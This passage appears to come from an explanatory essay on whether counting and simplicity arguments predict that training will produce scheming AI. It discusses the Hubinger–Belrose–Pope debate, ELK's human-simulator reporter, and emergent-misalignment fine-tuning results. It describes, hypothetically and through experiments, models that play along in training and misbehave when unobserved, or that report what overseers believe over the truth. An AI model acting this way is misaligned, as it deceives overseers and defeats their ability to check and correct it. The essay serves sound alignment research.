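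The arbitrary heights on the 10 new points don't affect this result, because they multiply the number of tables by 2^80 and divide each table's share by the same factor. The tables together get a smaller share than the line because each must store 160 bits of known heights, which the line computes from a much shorter rule.

The addition example works the same way. Storing 992 answers takes about 14,200 bits. If a program for addition takes 500 bits, it has over 2^13,000 times the weight of all the lookup tables combined. A counting argument over programs therefore predicts that the learner will generalise, so the parody doesn't apply to it.

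Evidence about weight space, which doesn't depend on universal machines, also supports this reply. Random weights tend to produce regular functions, and Scherlis and Belrose found smaller volumes for overfitted networks that had been poisoned. There are many bad solutions if we count functions, but each seems to occupy less of the weight space that training searches.

The participants also argued about whether this had been Hubinger's argument all along. Alex Turner, a researcher who had commented on a draft of Belrose and Pope's essay, pointed out that "only one" Christ makes no sense as a count of weight settings, because many settings compute any given function. Hubinger answered that the talk had presented the idea at a very high level and that he had never meant to count functions. Ryan Greenblatt, another alignment researcher, supported this account and noted that people who make such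 arguments usually talk about bits and complexity.

In the talk's question session, though, Hubinger had said that "model space" could mean either weights or functions, because the two correspond almost one to one. The reply to the parody instead requires many programs to correspond to the same function, since the line beats the tables only because it has 2^260 programs and each table has 2^40. Belrose and Pope's reading of the talk is therefore understandable, but critics still need to answer the version of the argument that counts programs.

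### The same calculation for goals

Suppose, as in Hubinger's three-part version, that all the candidate models share a world model and a planning procedure, so only the lengths of their goals matter. Suppose also that one aligned goal takes 50 bits to specify, and that 2^30 (about a billion) misaligned goals take 70 bits each and would all lead to good behaviour in training.

Each misaligned goal has about a millionth of the aligned goal's weight, but all 2^30 of them together have a weight of 2^30 × 2^-70, or 2^-40, compared with 2^-50 for the aligned goal. Under the universal prior, misalignment is therefore 2^10, or about a thousand, times as likely as alignment. Hubinger's shortcut of comparing only the simplest goal in each class would give the wrong answer here, because comparing 50 bits with 70 would make alignment about a million times as likely as misalignment.

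If each misaligned goal takes 15 more bits, perhaps because a schemer needs extra instructions to pursue it, the total weight of these goals falls to 2^30 × 2^-85, or 2^-55. The aligned goal then has 32 times their combined weight under the prior. The table shows how other small changes affect the result.

| Assumption | Aligned goal | All misaligned goals | Favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2^30 misaligned goals of 70 bits | 2^-50 | 2^-40 | Misaligned, 1,024 to 1 |
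| 15 more bits for each misaligned goal | 2^-50 | 2^-55 | Aligned, 32 to 1 |
| Only 2^20 misaligned goals of 70 bits | 2^-50 | 2^-50 | Neither |
| 2^30 misaligned goals, every length 1.5 times as great | 2^-75 | 2^-75 | Neither |

The last row uses the same factor of 1.5 that illustrated the difficulty Bushnaq raised about turning programs into weights. If a goal took 1.5 times as many bits to specify in a network as in a program, the misaligned goals would lose their whole advantage, even though the ranking of individual goals would stay the same. Nobody knows any of these numbers for a real network. Changing the universal machine could also shift the lengths by far more than 15 bits.

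The number of goals matters less than it seems to. Each misaligned goal's 70 bits can be split into 40 bits that all such goals share and 30 bits that pick out one goal from the billion. As with the heights on the new points, the 30 bits cancel, because they create 2^30 goals and make each one 2^30 times less probable. That leaves 40 bits to compare with the aligned goal's 50. On a universal prior, the counting argument therefore depends on whether "some long-term goal or other" takes fewer bits to specify than the aligned goal does, and a large number of possible goals doesn't settle that.

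The success of networks at addition is weak evidence about that comparison. Lookup tables do so badly because they have to store the training answers. A schemer doesn't, since it works out the right answers using the same knowledge as an honest model. A closer parallel to a schemer would be a program that adds correctly except when the first number is 4,321, when it always answers 7.

The 992 training problems contain at most 992 different first numbers, so at least 9,008 remain for an exception of this kind. Each can be paired with any of 19,999 fixed answers, which gives about 180 million functions that fit the training data. If the code for an exception takes 10 bits, on top of about 28 bits to specify the number and the answer, all 180 million functions together have about a thousandth of the weight of plain addition.

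The universal prior still favours plain addition over these functions, but by only about 10 bits, compared with more than 13,000 bits over the lookup tables. Good scores on ordinary tests are overwhelming evidence that a network hasn't learned a lookup table, but very weak evidence that it hasn't learned one of these functions, because each is wrong on only one problem in 10,000. Belrose and Pope's parody therefore refutes the inference from "more functions" to "more probable", but it doesn't show that training disfavours schemers.

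### Indifference and the universal prior

Belrose and Pope give a more general diagnosis than Hubinger does. They trace both counting arguments to the principle of indifference, the rule that we should give every possible outcome the same probability if we have no reason to favour any of them. Coins and dice seem to fit the principle only because people make them to land evenly. If we applied it to the angles at which a die might come to rest, we would expect dice to often balance on a corner.

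The principle also gives contradictory answers depending on how we describe the outcomes. In an example from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, which Belrose and Pope cite, a factory makes cubes with sides of up to 2 centimetres. If we are indifferent between side lengths, we should expect half of the cubes to have sides of 1 centimetre or less. If we are indifferent between volumes, which range up to 8 cubic centimetres, we should expect only an eighth of the cubes to be that small. Likewise, in the example of the line and the lookup tables, spreading probability evenly over functions gave the opposite answer to spreading it evenly over programs.

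The philosopher Michael Huemer suggests that we should apply indifference only to the more fundamental variable, the one that explains the others, which might avoid such contradictions. If a network had a separate "goal slot" whose contents explained everything it did, this restriction might allow us to count goals but not behaviours.

Belrose and Pope doubt that networks will have a separate goal that a general-purpose planner pursues. Training a whole network for a task generally works better than assembling it from reusable modules, and a planner that could serve any goal would have to contain knowledge it never uses for its current one. They prefer to treat a goal as a summary of behaviour. They also argue that even if a system contains an explicit objective, the system as a whole needn't pursue it. In their example, a hospital's software asks a language model for many plans and picks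 the one that a classifier rates least likely to end in a malpractice lawsuit. They expect that, with enough plans to choose from, the software will pick one that fools the classifier, such as telling staff to keep cleaning the operating room and never operate, rather than plot against potential litigants.

Carlsmith objected that people do have goals that explain their behaviour. Someone who books a flight to New York usually does so because they plan to go there, and an AI that reasons in the same way would have goals in a fairly ordinary sense. That seems right, so Belrose and Pope's argument works better against the assumption that there must be a goal slot than against the possibility of goal-directed AI. But the calculation with 50 and 70 bits also assumes that a designer could replace one goal with any of a billion others and leave the rest of the model unchanged.

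Hubinger and Belrose then disagreed about whether the universal prior is itself an indifference principle. Belrose called the description a misnomer, because no probability distribution can give every infinite string of bits the same positive probability. Belrose also argued that the universal prior makes a substantive assumption about the world by giving short programs exponentially more weight than long ones. Hubinger replied that this weighting is not an assumption, because it follows from feeding the machine fair coin flips.

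Hubinger is right about the derivation, because fair coin flips make all opening sequences of the same length equally likely, even though each infinite string has probability zero. But Belrose is right that the resulting prior isn't neutral, because it still depends on the choice of machine. Biased coins also generate the same class of priors, so the coin's fairness can't justify the prior.

Random weights avoid this problem because they don't require an assumption of indifference. Engineers choose a distribution for a network's initial weights and the computer draws from it, so the function prior describes how often that procedure produces each function. Belrose accepts the chosen distribution as the correct measure for the starting weights, and for the same reason doesn't call the resulting calculation a counting argument.

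### Evidence about gradient descent

By the end of the exchange, Hubinger and Turner agreed that counting functions is a mistake. Belrose objects to all indifference reasoning, whether it is applied to functions or to anything else. All three would accept an argument based on how much of weight space leads to scheming, measured under the distribution from which engineers actually draw the weights. Hubinger and Turner also agreed that nobody yet understands weight space well enough to make such an argument.

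They continued to disagree about whether a result under the universal prior is any evidence about SGD. Hubinger said that Solomonoff induction is obviously wrong in many ways as a model of deep learning, and that Kolmogorov complexity captures some important facts about how networks generalise but gets others badly wrong. Hubinger brought it up to expose an error in Belrose and Pope's reasoning, and compared the formalism to a proof checker, which can show that a conclusion doesn't follow from its premises but can't show that the premises are true.

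This is a legitimate use of the universal prior. Belrose and Pope's parody is supposed to show that counting arguments in general predict overfitting. Hubinger can refute that with a single way of counting that doesn't predict overfitting, even if it doesn't describe real networks. But to predict what SGD will produce, the prior would have to resemble the one that SGD follows. The argument would then depend on steps 2 and 3 again, and the proof-checker comparison supports neither.

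Hubinger thinks the argument survives more realistic assumptions. One can restrict it to algorithms of a fixed size, or replace program length with circuit size or a penalty on running time, and most such changes seem to Hubinger to leave the conclusion the same. Hubinger once hoped that a prior favouring small circuits would rule out deceptive alignment, but no longer believes it does. These judgements may be correct, but Hubinger acknowledged that little careful published analysis supported them, and had come to prefer experiments such as *Sleeper Agents* to theory.

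Belrose replied that deep learning adjusts the weights of a network whose structure, size and running time are all fixed, rather than searching over programs or circuits of varying length. In Belrose's view, using an obviously wrong formalism is worse than having none. Belrose said that if the real argument concerns the priors of networks, its defenders should make it with existing tools for studying those priors, such as the infinite-width Gaussian process and extensions that approximate the effects of training.

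Hubinger welcomed that as exactly the right sort of counting argument but warned that it is hard to connect such low-level mathematics to a property like deception. A Gaussian process can assign a probability to a set of labels for a thousand images, but to apply it to scheming, someone would have to specify which outputs on which inputs make a network a schemer. Until someone does, the claim that more weight settings lead to scheming than to honesty is, as Belrose put it, empirical and could easily turn out to be false.

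Turner criticized the use of the universal prior more strongly than Belrose did, calling an argument based on it even weaker than one that counts functions, since functions at least relate to networks. Turner also worried that mathematical notation was giving informal guesses more credibility than they deserved, and concluded that the prominent counting arguments provide approximately no evidence that pretraining and light reinforcement learning will produce schemers. The conclusion covers only systems that developers don't deliberately train to pursue goals, and Turner remained concerned about people building autonomous agents on purpose.

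Greenblatt's position was between Hubinger's and Turner's. Greenblatt thought that no counting argument was solid and that Hubinger's written versions were very loose, but that the underlying intuition held up reasonably well when worked through in specific cases. For instance, Greenblatt saw good arguments for a serious probability of scheming if a model did have a fixed goal slot. Greenblatt also guessed that Hubinger's overall estimate was perhaps three times too high, a much smaller correction than Turner's.

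Belrose and Pope conclude that the probability of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1% or less. Their criticism of counting arguments can't support a figure that low by itself, because rebutting an argument for scheming only returns us to the probability we would have assigned without it. Getting from there to 0.1% requires positive evidence that training avoids schemers. They offer some brief arguments of that kind, based on the inductive biases of networks, and their estimate has to depend mostly on these.

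### Restatements from 2025 and 2026

The argument resurfaced when readers reassessed Belrose and Pope's essay after the release of GPT-5 in 2025. One reviewer praised its central point that reasoning from the number of possible goals would also imply that networks can't generalise. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied in a comment on the essay that counting and simplicity are "two sides of the same coin". The list of goals that begins with "aardvark" and "abacus" is much longer than a list containing only "helpfulness", and the text "the goal is" is shorter than "the goal is helpfulness". If a program contains only the shorter text, its goal will be whatever random bits come next in memory.

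As in the example with a billion goals, the penalty for the random bits cancels out, because the program works whatever values they take. The reviewer sharply lowered the essay's rating in response, explaining that the original praise had assumed that networks penalise long computations as well as long programs. Byrnes accepts that a penalty on long computations would count against scheming, since a deceiver has to keep track of both the truth and its story, but thinks the effect might be tiny.

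Byrnes's version depends on random bits making a usable goal. Every entry in a list of English nouns names something one could want, but random numbers in part of a network might produce no coherent aim. If only about one in a million (1 in 2^20) random settings of those numbers gave the network a stable long-term goal, the 40 bits that misaligned goals share would become 60, and the aligned goal, at 50 bits, would again be more probable. Nobody has estimated this fraction for any network.

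Byrnes also states an assumption that most versions leave implicit: the argument applies only to a system that training has already made capable enough to see that playing along serves its goal. For such a system, almost any long-term goal would lead to good behaviour in training. Random networks can't plan or deceive, so a simple count of networks is evidence against such abilities. Byrnes agrees that if scheming is unrealistic for other reasons, counting arguments provide negligible evidence of danger.

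The reviewer also asked what counting adds once we weight goals by their simplicity. We can infer that a given lottery ticket will probably lose from the fact that most tickets lose, but only because every ticket has the same chance. If a coin comes up heads 600 times in 1,000 flips, almost all possible values for its bias are wrong, but we can still be confident that the true value is close to 0.6. Another participant answered that counting always requires a measure, and thought that on every reasonable measure of a network's prior, the unwanted ways of generalising from the training data have far more total weight than the wanted ones.

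The reviewer responded by asking why the same reasoning doesn't rule out image classifiers, speech synthesis and helpful chatbots, which all depend on networks generalising as their developers wanted. For example, assistants trained to follow instructions in English also follow them in other languages. A defender can say that these systems aren't yet capable enough to scheme, so their good behaviour doesn't test the claim. That reply is consistent with Byrnes's version, but it also means that deep learning's successes so far can't confirm the measure on which unwanted generalisations are supposed to dominate.

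In May 2026, a critic offered a parallel from biology. The critic supposed that very few of the possible DNA sequences for an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, and that most would produce shapeless lumps of brain tissue. Yet many intelligent animals have legs, because legs were useful in the environments where those animals evolved. Counting possible genomes would not have predicted this, and counting possible minds might similarly fail to predict what training selects for.

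The critic nevertheless allowed that counting should provide some evidence, but weaker evidence the less the count resembles how developers train their systems. A defender of counting arguments still expected that a superintelligent network with randomly chosen weights would almost certainly be unfriendly, but conceded that pretraining on human text would improve the odds enormously and that later training would change them again. On that view, a count provides only the starting odds, and almost all the effort must go into estimating how much each stage of training changes them.

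## Arguments that compare the description lengths of goals

Some arguments about learned goals claim that one kind of goal has a shorter description than another, rather than counting the candidates, and infer that training will favour it. This inference needs step 4, the assumption that our estimates of a goal's description length track the complexity that training responds to. The estimated length can be far smaller if the description can use what the network has already learned.

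### Descriptions that use existing concepts

The conditional complexity of x given y, written K(x|y), is the length of the shortest program that outputs x when the universal machine can also read y. If y is a novel and x is the same novel in capital letters, K(x) may be over a million bits, but K(x|y) is tiny because a short program can capitalize y.

Suppose the goal "be helpful" takes a million bits to specify from scratch, because the program must define people, requests and what counts as help, while "make as much hydrogen as possible" takes only 10,000. The hydrogen goal is then simpler by 990,000 bits. Let y be a world model, meaning a network's stored knowledge about the world, and suppose it holds about a million concepts (2^20) in a numbered list that includes both helpfulness and hydrogen. A program that is given y can specify either goal as "pursue concept number n". The number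 takes 20 bits and the instruction takes c bits, so each goal has a conditional complexity of at most 20 + c bits. Given y, the complexities of the two goals therefore differ by at most 20 + c bits, and either goal could be the simpler one.

If both candidate networks need the same world model, the relevant quantity is the goal's description length given that world model. The complexity of a world model and a goal together is roughly K(world model) + K(goal | world model), and the first term is the same for both networks. If a network acquired its goal before it had the relevant concepts, the goal's description length from scratch would matter more.

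Conditional complexity still depends on the choice of universal machine, and a 20-bit gap is well within a typical invariance constant. Real networks also don't keep their concepts in a numbered list. K(x|y) doesn't determine how much gradient descent must change a network to turn one of its concepts into a goal, because that depends on the network itself.

### Learned search as a compressed policy

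An older argument concerns the procedure a network uses to pursue a goal. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues argue that a bias towards compact policies favours networks that search for good actions over networks that store what to do in each case. They call the searching networks mesa-optimisers. Their example is a network that learns to find its way through a single long maze.

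Suppose a maze has 1,000 junctions with two exits each, so a list of the correct turns takes 1,000 bits. A general maze-solving program might take 300 bits, because it can read the maze from its input. K(path) could then be 1,000 while K(path | maze) is at most 300. A learner that selected for short programs would choose the solver, which also works on new mazes.

These lengths assume a language with loops, where an instruction can be written once and repeated as often as necessary. In a network whose signals pass through each layer only once, every repetition needs its own weights. If one step of the search takes 100 bits of weights and the maze needs 1,000 steps, the search takes 100,000 bits, a hundred times as many as the list of turns. A recurrent network reuses its weights and avoids most of this extra length, so which solution is shorter can depend on the architecture.

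Hubinger and colleagues were aware of much of this. They expected a penalty on running time to work against search, and conjectured that the smallest Boolean circuit that solves a problem is never a mesa-optimiser. They also pointed out that evolution is under more pressure to compress than training is, because evolution has to specify a brain through DNA, whereas training sets a network's weights directly. Finally, gradient descent has to reach the search algorithm by small improvements, and much of the algorithm may need to be in place before it helps.

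The same paper has another argument for search that doesn't rely on short descriptions. Suppose training can supply P bits of optimisation, where each bit halves the set of remaining policies, and must divide them among N situations that need completely different policies. Producing a network that can do x bits of search for itself uses up f(x) of those bits. Each situation then receives

(P − f(x))/N + x.

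Let P be 10,000 bits, and suppose that the ability to do 20 bits of search uses up 2,000 of them. With 10 situations, each receives 1,000 bits without search and 820 with it. With 1,000 situations, each receives 10 bits without search and 28 with it. Search is therefore the better use of P once the situations are varied enough. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that this is a toy model, and nobody knows f(x) for a real network. But it gives a better reason than the maze does to expect search in general-purpose systems, because it would hold even if training had no preference for short programs.

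In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Hubinger guessed that most systems at the time did not search internally in this sense. Even if later systems do, the argument so far doesn't show what they search for.

### Whether a schemer's goal is shorter

Hubinger and colleagues also argued that the intended goal is unlikely to be the simplest one that works in training, because many other goals would work too and some of them are probably simpler. Their main example is human evolution. For people to have cared directly about spreading their genes, they would have needed an innate model of DNA, because early humans could not have learned that it existed from anything they saw or heard. Food and pain are easy to specify in terms of the senses. In the notation above, genetic fitness had a much higher complexity given the available data than pain did. The comparison is less worrying for a language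 model, whose training text includes a great deal about helpfulness and honesty.

Carlsmith analyses the claim that schemers have simpler goals, and begins by asking what "simpler" means. Hubinger measures simplicity by code length, which Carlsmith calls "re-writing simplicity" and criticises for depending on the programming language. Carlsmith prefers "parameter simplicity", roughly the number of parameters the network uses to encode the algorithm. This measure does not depend on a programming language. It also provides a reason why training would favour simple goals, since a goal that uses fewer parameters leaves more of them for tasks that earn reward.

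Carlsmith then estimates how many parameters a simple goal could save. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters and uses at most 1% of them to represent at least 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty. Each concept then takes at most about a million parameters. A schemer whose goal needed only one parameter would save at most about a millionth of the model's parameters.

Even that figure is too high, because a schemer also needs the concept of honesty to pass for an honest model. The only remaining difference is in how many parameters it takes to turn each of two known concepts into a goal. Carlsmith compares pleasure with wabi-sabi, a Japanese ideal of imperfect and impermanent beauty. Wabi-sabi may be harder to learn, but once someone has learned both concepts, pursuing wabi-sabi doesn't obviously take more parameters than pursuing pleasure.

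A defender of the argument can reply that some concepts take fewer bits to point to than others. If pleasure is number 15 in the network's list of concepts and wabi-sabi is number 125,355, their numbers take 4 and 17 bits. A schemer could have whichever suitable goal came earliest in the list, whereas an aligned model needs a particular entry that might come much later. Carlsmith thinks this is probably the best version of the argument, but expects the advantage to be very small. Even if the model had 2^50 concepts, an average pointer would need at most 50 bits. At one parameter per bit, 50 bits would use one twenty-billionth of the parameters in a trillion-parameter model.

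Whether 50 bits is small depends on why training favours simplicity. If it does so because spare parameters improve performance, 50 parameters in a trillion would make no noticeable difference. But if steps 2 and 3 hold, a 50-bit advantage makes one goal about a quadrillion times as probable as the other, however large the network is. Carlsmith declines to assume that probability follows simplicity in this way. The evidence for steps 2 and 3 is also too imprecise to support that assumption, since even the closest match between SGD and random sampling allowed errors of six or seven bits in the odds between two functions. In addition, a bit in an imaginary list of concepts need not correspond to a halving of weight space.

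Carlsmith derives an odd prediction from the stronger assumption. If training selects very hard for simple goals, and the path it takes doesn't matter, it should produce a schemer with the simplest possible long-term goal. A model trained only on collecting gold coins might then have the goal of maximising hydrogen. Carlsmith is sceptical of such predictions. One could avoid them by supposing that concepts which matter during training need less extra description to turn into goals, but the intended goal is one of those concepts, so it would have the same advantage.

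Any benefit of a simpler goal must be weighed against the extra reasoning that scheming requires. Carlsmith notes that a schemer, unlike other models, has to decide to play along with training and work out when to stop, for example. Carlsmith considers this disadvantage more important than the benefit of a simpler goal, and *Scheming AIs* rates the simplicity argument well below the counting argument, partly because the benefit seems so small.

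Weighing a shorter description against extra computing time requires a rule for converting time into bits, and different measures use different rules. Levin complexity adds one bit each time the running time doubles. Scheming that used 0.1% more computing time would add about 0.001 bits, so a description one bit shorter would outweigh it. But a network of fixed depth has a limited number of steps to produce each output, and a step used for scheming may be lost to the task. The same 0.1% could then matter far more than a few parameters, or very little if the model has steps to spare or can settle on its strategy once and rarely reconsider it.

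### Belrose and Pope's objections

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope object that "simplicity" is too ambiguous to support the argument. If "simple" just means "likely", as in Carlsmith's trivial simplicity, our intuitions about which goals sound simple are not evidence about which goals training will produce. If it means something else, proponents need independent evidence that training favours that kind of simplicity.

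This demand is fair, and the experiments on random weights met a similar one by fixing their measure in advance. There is no comparable result for arguments about goals, because nobody has measured the description lengths of an honest goal and a scheming one in the same network and checked whether training favours the shorter.

Belrose and Pope also parody the simplicity argument. An overfitted network could compute something very simple, such as a constant, on every input outside its training set, so the argument seems to predict overfitting. But such a network must also recognise the training inputs and answer them correctly. In the addition experiment from the previous section, if the 992 training problems were a random sample of the 100 million possible ones, a list identifying them would take about 18,000 bits. "Add on these problems and otherwise answer 0" is therefore much longer than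 "add". A schemer also has to tell training from a real opportunity, but it can use its general knowledge instead of a list. The parody works against informal appeals to the simplicity of goals, but not against arguments that compare the lengths of whole programs.

Belrose and Pope also object that networks favour smooth, low-frequency functions, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour dramatically when subtle cues indicate that it could get away with misbehaving. They infer that this bias makes scheming less likely.

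The strength of this objection depends on how one measures smoothness. Suppose a network reads a string of bits and misbehaves only when 20 particular bits are all 1, which happens in about one random input in a million. Flipping a bit changes the output only if the input meets this condition or is one flip away from it. The average sensitivity, which is the average number of single-bit flips that change the output, is therefore 40/2^20, or about 0.00004, compared with 1 for a function that copies a single input bit. By this measure, a function that changes abruptly but very rarely is almost as smooth as a constant function. The network's function does contain a component of frequency 20, the parity of all 20 bits, but its size is about one in a million.

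A bias against every sharp change, however rare, would count against both scheming and ordinary competence, because a useful assistant has to respond in opposite ways to "Delete the file" and "Do not delete the file", which are nearly the same text.

Networks can learn such distinctions because their later layers work with features that earlier layers have computed. Suppose the early layers compute a number z, which is near 0 when the situation looks like a test and near 1 when it looks like a real opportunity. If the network's tendency to misbehave equals z, it is a linear function of z, which is about as smooth as a non-constant function can be. But changing a few words in the input could move z from 0.1 to 0.9, so the same tendency can change sharply as a function of the text. We therefore can't infer much about smoothness over learned concepts from a bias towards smoothness over raw inputs.

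If restated in terms of concepts, the objection would apply to a network that represents tests and real opportunities as nearly the same, because a small change in z would have to produce a large change in behaviour. The objection would be much weaker against a model that clearly distinguishes the two, and the scheming argument is about such models. A cue that seems subtle to a person may greatly change the network's internal features.

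### Reporting the truth or predicting a human's answer

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) raises a similar question about description length for honest reporting. It considers an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. The AI has a predictor, which forecasts what a camera will show after a sequence of actions, and a reporter, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. People train the reporter on cases easy enough for them to label correctly.

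Two reporters would do equally well on those cases. The "direct translator" converts what the predictor has worked out into human terms. The "human simulator" works out what a person watching the video would believe. If a thief replaces the diamond with a perfect fake, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, and the human simulator answers that it is safe.

Whether a penalty on length favours the direct translator or the human simulator depends on how many bits it takes to define human concepts in the predictor's terms. The translator only has to define these concepts, whereas the simulator needs a whole model of how people reason. Suppose that this model takes a million bits and that the translator must define 1,000 concepts. At 100 bits per concept, the translator would take 100,000 bits, and the penalty would favour it. But if the predictor represents the world as the positions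 of atoms, each definition might take 10,000 bits. The translator would then take 10 million bits, and the penalty would favour the simulator.

Christiano and colleagues therefore reject the length penalty as a guarantee. They want methods that work in the worst case, so they reject a proposal if they find one plausible counterexample. Such a counterexample doesn't imply that the human simulator is usually shorter. *Prizes for ELK proposals*, a follow-up, lists the conditions that make the problem especially hard, including a severe mismatch between the predictor's concepts and ours.

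The lengths in this example are conditional on the predictor, and what the predictor has learned can help either reporter. A predictor trained on human writing has probably learned a lot about what people believe. The human simulator might then need only a short pointer to that knowledge, which would remove the translator's initial advantage. If the predictor's own concepts are roughly human, the translator also needs only a short pointer. Christiano and colleagues thought this might be true of language models, but they also thought some of the models' reasoning might have no short explanation in human terms.

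Some evidence suggests that the truth can be easy to read from a network's internal state. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) describes models that answer untruthfully when the name "Bob" appears in the prompt. The researchers trained probes, which are classifiers that read a model's internal activity, on easy questions in prompts containing the name "Alice". These probes still recovered the truth to a significant extent on hard questions in prompts containing "Bob", so the models had kept a usable representation of the truth while giving false answers. But the success of a probe trained to find the truth doesn't show which reporter training would produce if both reporters fitted the labels.

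Penalising computing time instead of length has a similar problem. The direct translator should save time by reusing results that the predictor has already computed, but if the predictor is very large, finding and combining the relevant results could take longer than imitating a person's reasoning. Christiano and colleagues also considered penalising reporters that depend on the predictor's final output, since the predictor usually computes what happens to the diamond before it computes the video. Their counterexample is a thief who tampers with the camera before deciding whether to steal anything. The tampering settles what people will believe before the diamond's fate is decided, so a reporter can produce the false answer sooner than the true one.

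Another suggestion was to reward reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's state, as a truthful reporter's answers should. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes how a human simulator could also earn this reward. It could use the predictor's state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations that a person would consider possible, so its answers would vary without tracking the truth. If human simulation is much shorter and faster than translation, this modified version is too.

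Predictable mistakes in the labels favor the human simulator. Suppose people label 10,000 cases and get 1% of them wrong in ways that a model of human reasoning can predict. The simulator reproduces those mistakes, while the translator needs about 800 extra bits to record which 100 labels are wrong. With 100,000 cases and the same error rate, the translator would need about 8,000 extra bits, so enough data would outweigh any fixed advantage it has in length. Random mistakes would not have this effect, because neither reporter could predict them.

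*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* draws the same distinction between errors. According to the paper, models will probably learn systematic mistakes in their feedback, such as a preference for agreement, rather than smooth them over. To counter this, it proposes describing the evaluator in each training prompt, then describing a better evaluator when people use the model. In a small test, a model judged whether users' answers to addition problems were correct, and earned reward for agreeing with wrong answers. The training prompts included a description of how easily the evaluator could be swayed. When the researchers then described a strict evaluator that had not appeared in training, the model accepted 21.6% of wrong answers, compared with 47.9% after ordinary training.

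A short description was thus enough to make the model apply a standard that the training had not rewarded, as one would expect if the model already had the concept of a strict evaluator. But the model learned to follow the descriptions well in only six of the nine training runs. All nine started from the same pretrained model and used the same reward, differing only in their random seeds. So the intended rule was equally short given the model's existing concepts in every run, but the model still failed to learn it in three of them.

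## Experiments on which of two fitting behaviours training selects

Experiments can test simplicity arguments when two behaviours fit the training data equally well but differ on other inputs. Researchers train a model and see which behaviour it shows on those inputs. The result tests a simplicity argument only if someone ranked the two behaviours by a stated measure of simplicity before training. Most of the relevant experiments had other purposes, so anyone who uses them to test simplicity arguments has to rank the behaviours afterwards.

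### Narrow and general misalignment

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models to write insecure code and found that the models also gave harmful answers to unrelated questions. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) recounts that 6,000 examples of insecure code were enough to make a model praise dictators and recommend crimes. When Betley and colleagues presented the same code as material for a security course, the effect largely disappeared.

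Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues then produced cleaner cases by fine-tuning models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations for extreme sports. According to *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), the effect appeared in three families of models, even when training could adjust only a rank-1 adapter, which changes a layer's output along a single direction. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), models gave misaligned answers to questions outside those subjects 26.8% of the time after fine-tuning on the medical data, 34.5% after the financial data and 27.3% after the sports data.

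A model could fit the medical data equally well by giving bad advice only about medicine or by giving bad advice about everything. The general behaviour has the shorter description in English because it needs no condition about the topic. But someone who measured simplicity by how little the model's answers change overall would have predicted the narrow behaviour. Either prediction would have seemed reasonable before the experiment.

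Soligo and colleagues also looked for a way to train the narrow behaviour. They added a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the original model's. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) gives the general form:

total loss = ordinary training loss + λ × KL divergence from the original model,

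where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the original model gives a good answer with probability 0.9 and a bad one with probability 0.1, and the new model gives each with probability 0.5. The divergence is then about 0.74 bits. A penalty on the medical questions themselves would also resist the bad medical advice. To separate the two behaviours, the penalty has to act on questions about other topics, where only the general behaviour departs from the original model.

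According to the summary in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026), the general solution was much easier to reach than the narrow one, as measured by efficiency and stability. Roughly, a solution is more efficient if it achieves the same training loss with a smaller change to the weights, and more stable if perturbing the weights raises its loss less.

These measures assess simplicity using the network's weights and loss, so researchers don't have to translate either behaviour into a program. The measures also reflect what the model has already learned, because the size of the change depends on where fine-tuning starts.

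Converting such a comparison into odds also requires choosing a prior over the weights. Suppose the general solution needs a weight change of norm 1 and the narrow one a change of norm 1.5. Under a bell-curve prior centred on the original weights, with a spread of 0.1 for each weight, the density at the general solution is about 2^90 times the density at the narrow one. With a spread of 0.2, the factor is about 2^23. The ranking is the same in both cases, but the strength of the preference depends on the chosen spread.

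The result doesn't test Kolmogorov complexity, because a comparison of program lengths would probably have given the same ranking. In the previous section's example of a numbered list of concepts, the program for the narrow behaviour needs an extra pointer to "medicine", which takes about 20 bits, and an instruction to check the topic. The general behaviour therefore has the shorter program, but the difference is so small that changing the universal machine could reverse the ranking. To separate the two measures, an experiment would need a pair of behaviours in which the one with the shorter program requires the larger change to the weights.

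Researchers also applied the measures of efficiency and stability after the fact, to explain a tendency they already knew about, that models learn the general behaviour. A stronger test would be to measure both solutions for a new pair of behaviours, publish a prediction of which one training will select, and only then train a model without the penalty.

Zhang and colleagues tried to find the narrow behaviour without a penalty by varying the learning-rate schedule. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* reports 29 schedules for one model and one dataset. None achieved better behaviour on other topics with an equal or lower training loss. Across their other models and datasets, broad misalignment mostly increased as the training loss fell. This suggests that the preference for the general behaviour doesn't depend on a particular schedule, though all 29 runs may have ended in much the same region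 of weight space.

### What the model had already learned

Nadaf offers a more specific explanation of why the general behaviour is so easy to learn. Nadaf had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a model with 14 billion parameters, read the same answers twice, once with the speaker described as reckless and once with the same speaker described as cautious. Nadaf then recorded how the model's internal activity differed between the two readings. In each of four unrelated domains, Nadaf summarised the difference by four directions in the 5,120-dimensional space of that activity. The directions from different domains overlapped 657 times as much as random ones would.

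Nadaf then removed these directions from the model's activity throughout fine-tuning on bad advice. Broad misalignment fell from 27.7% of answers to zero, while removing random directions left it at 27.5%. Adding the directions to the original model, without any fine-tuning, produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. So the model seems to have had a general representation of a reckless speaker before the fine-tuning. In terms of conditional complexity, "answer as a reckless speaker would" could be a short description given this model, even if it would be long without the model.

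But removing the directions also stopped the model from giving bad advice in the training domain, so it did not leave a narrow solution behind. Nadaf suggests that recklessness about one subject may be part of the same disposition, and this experiment can't separate the two.

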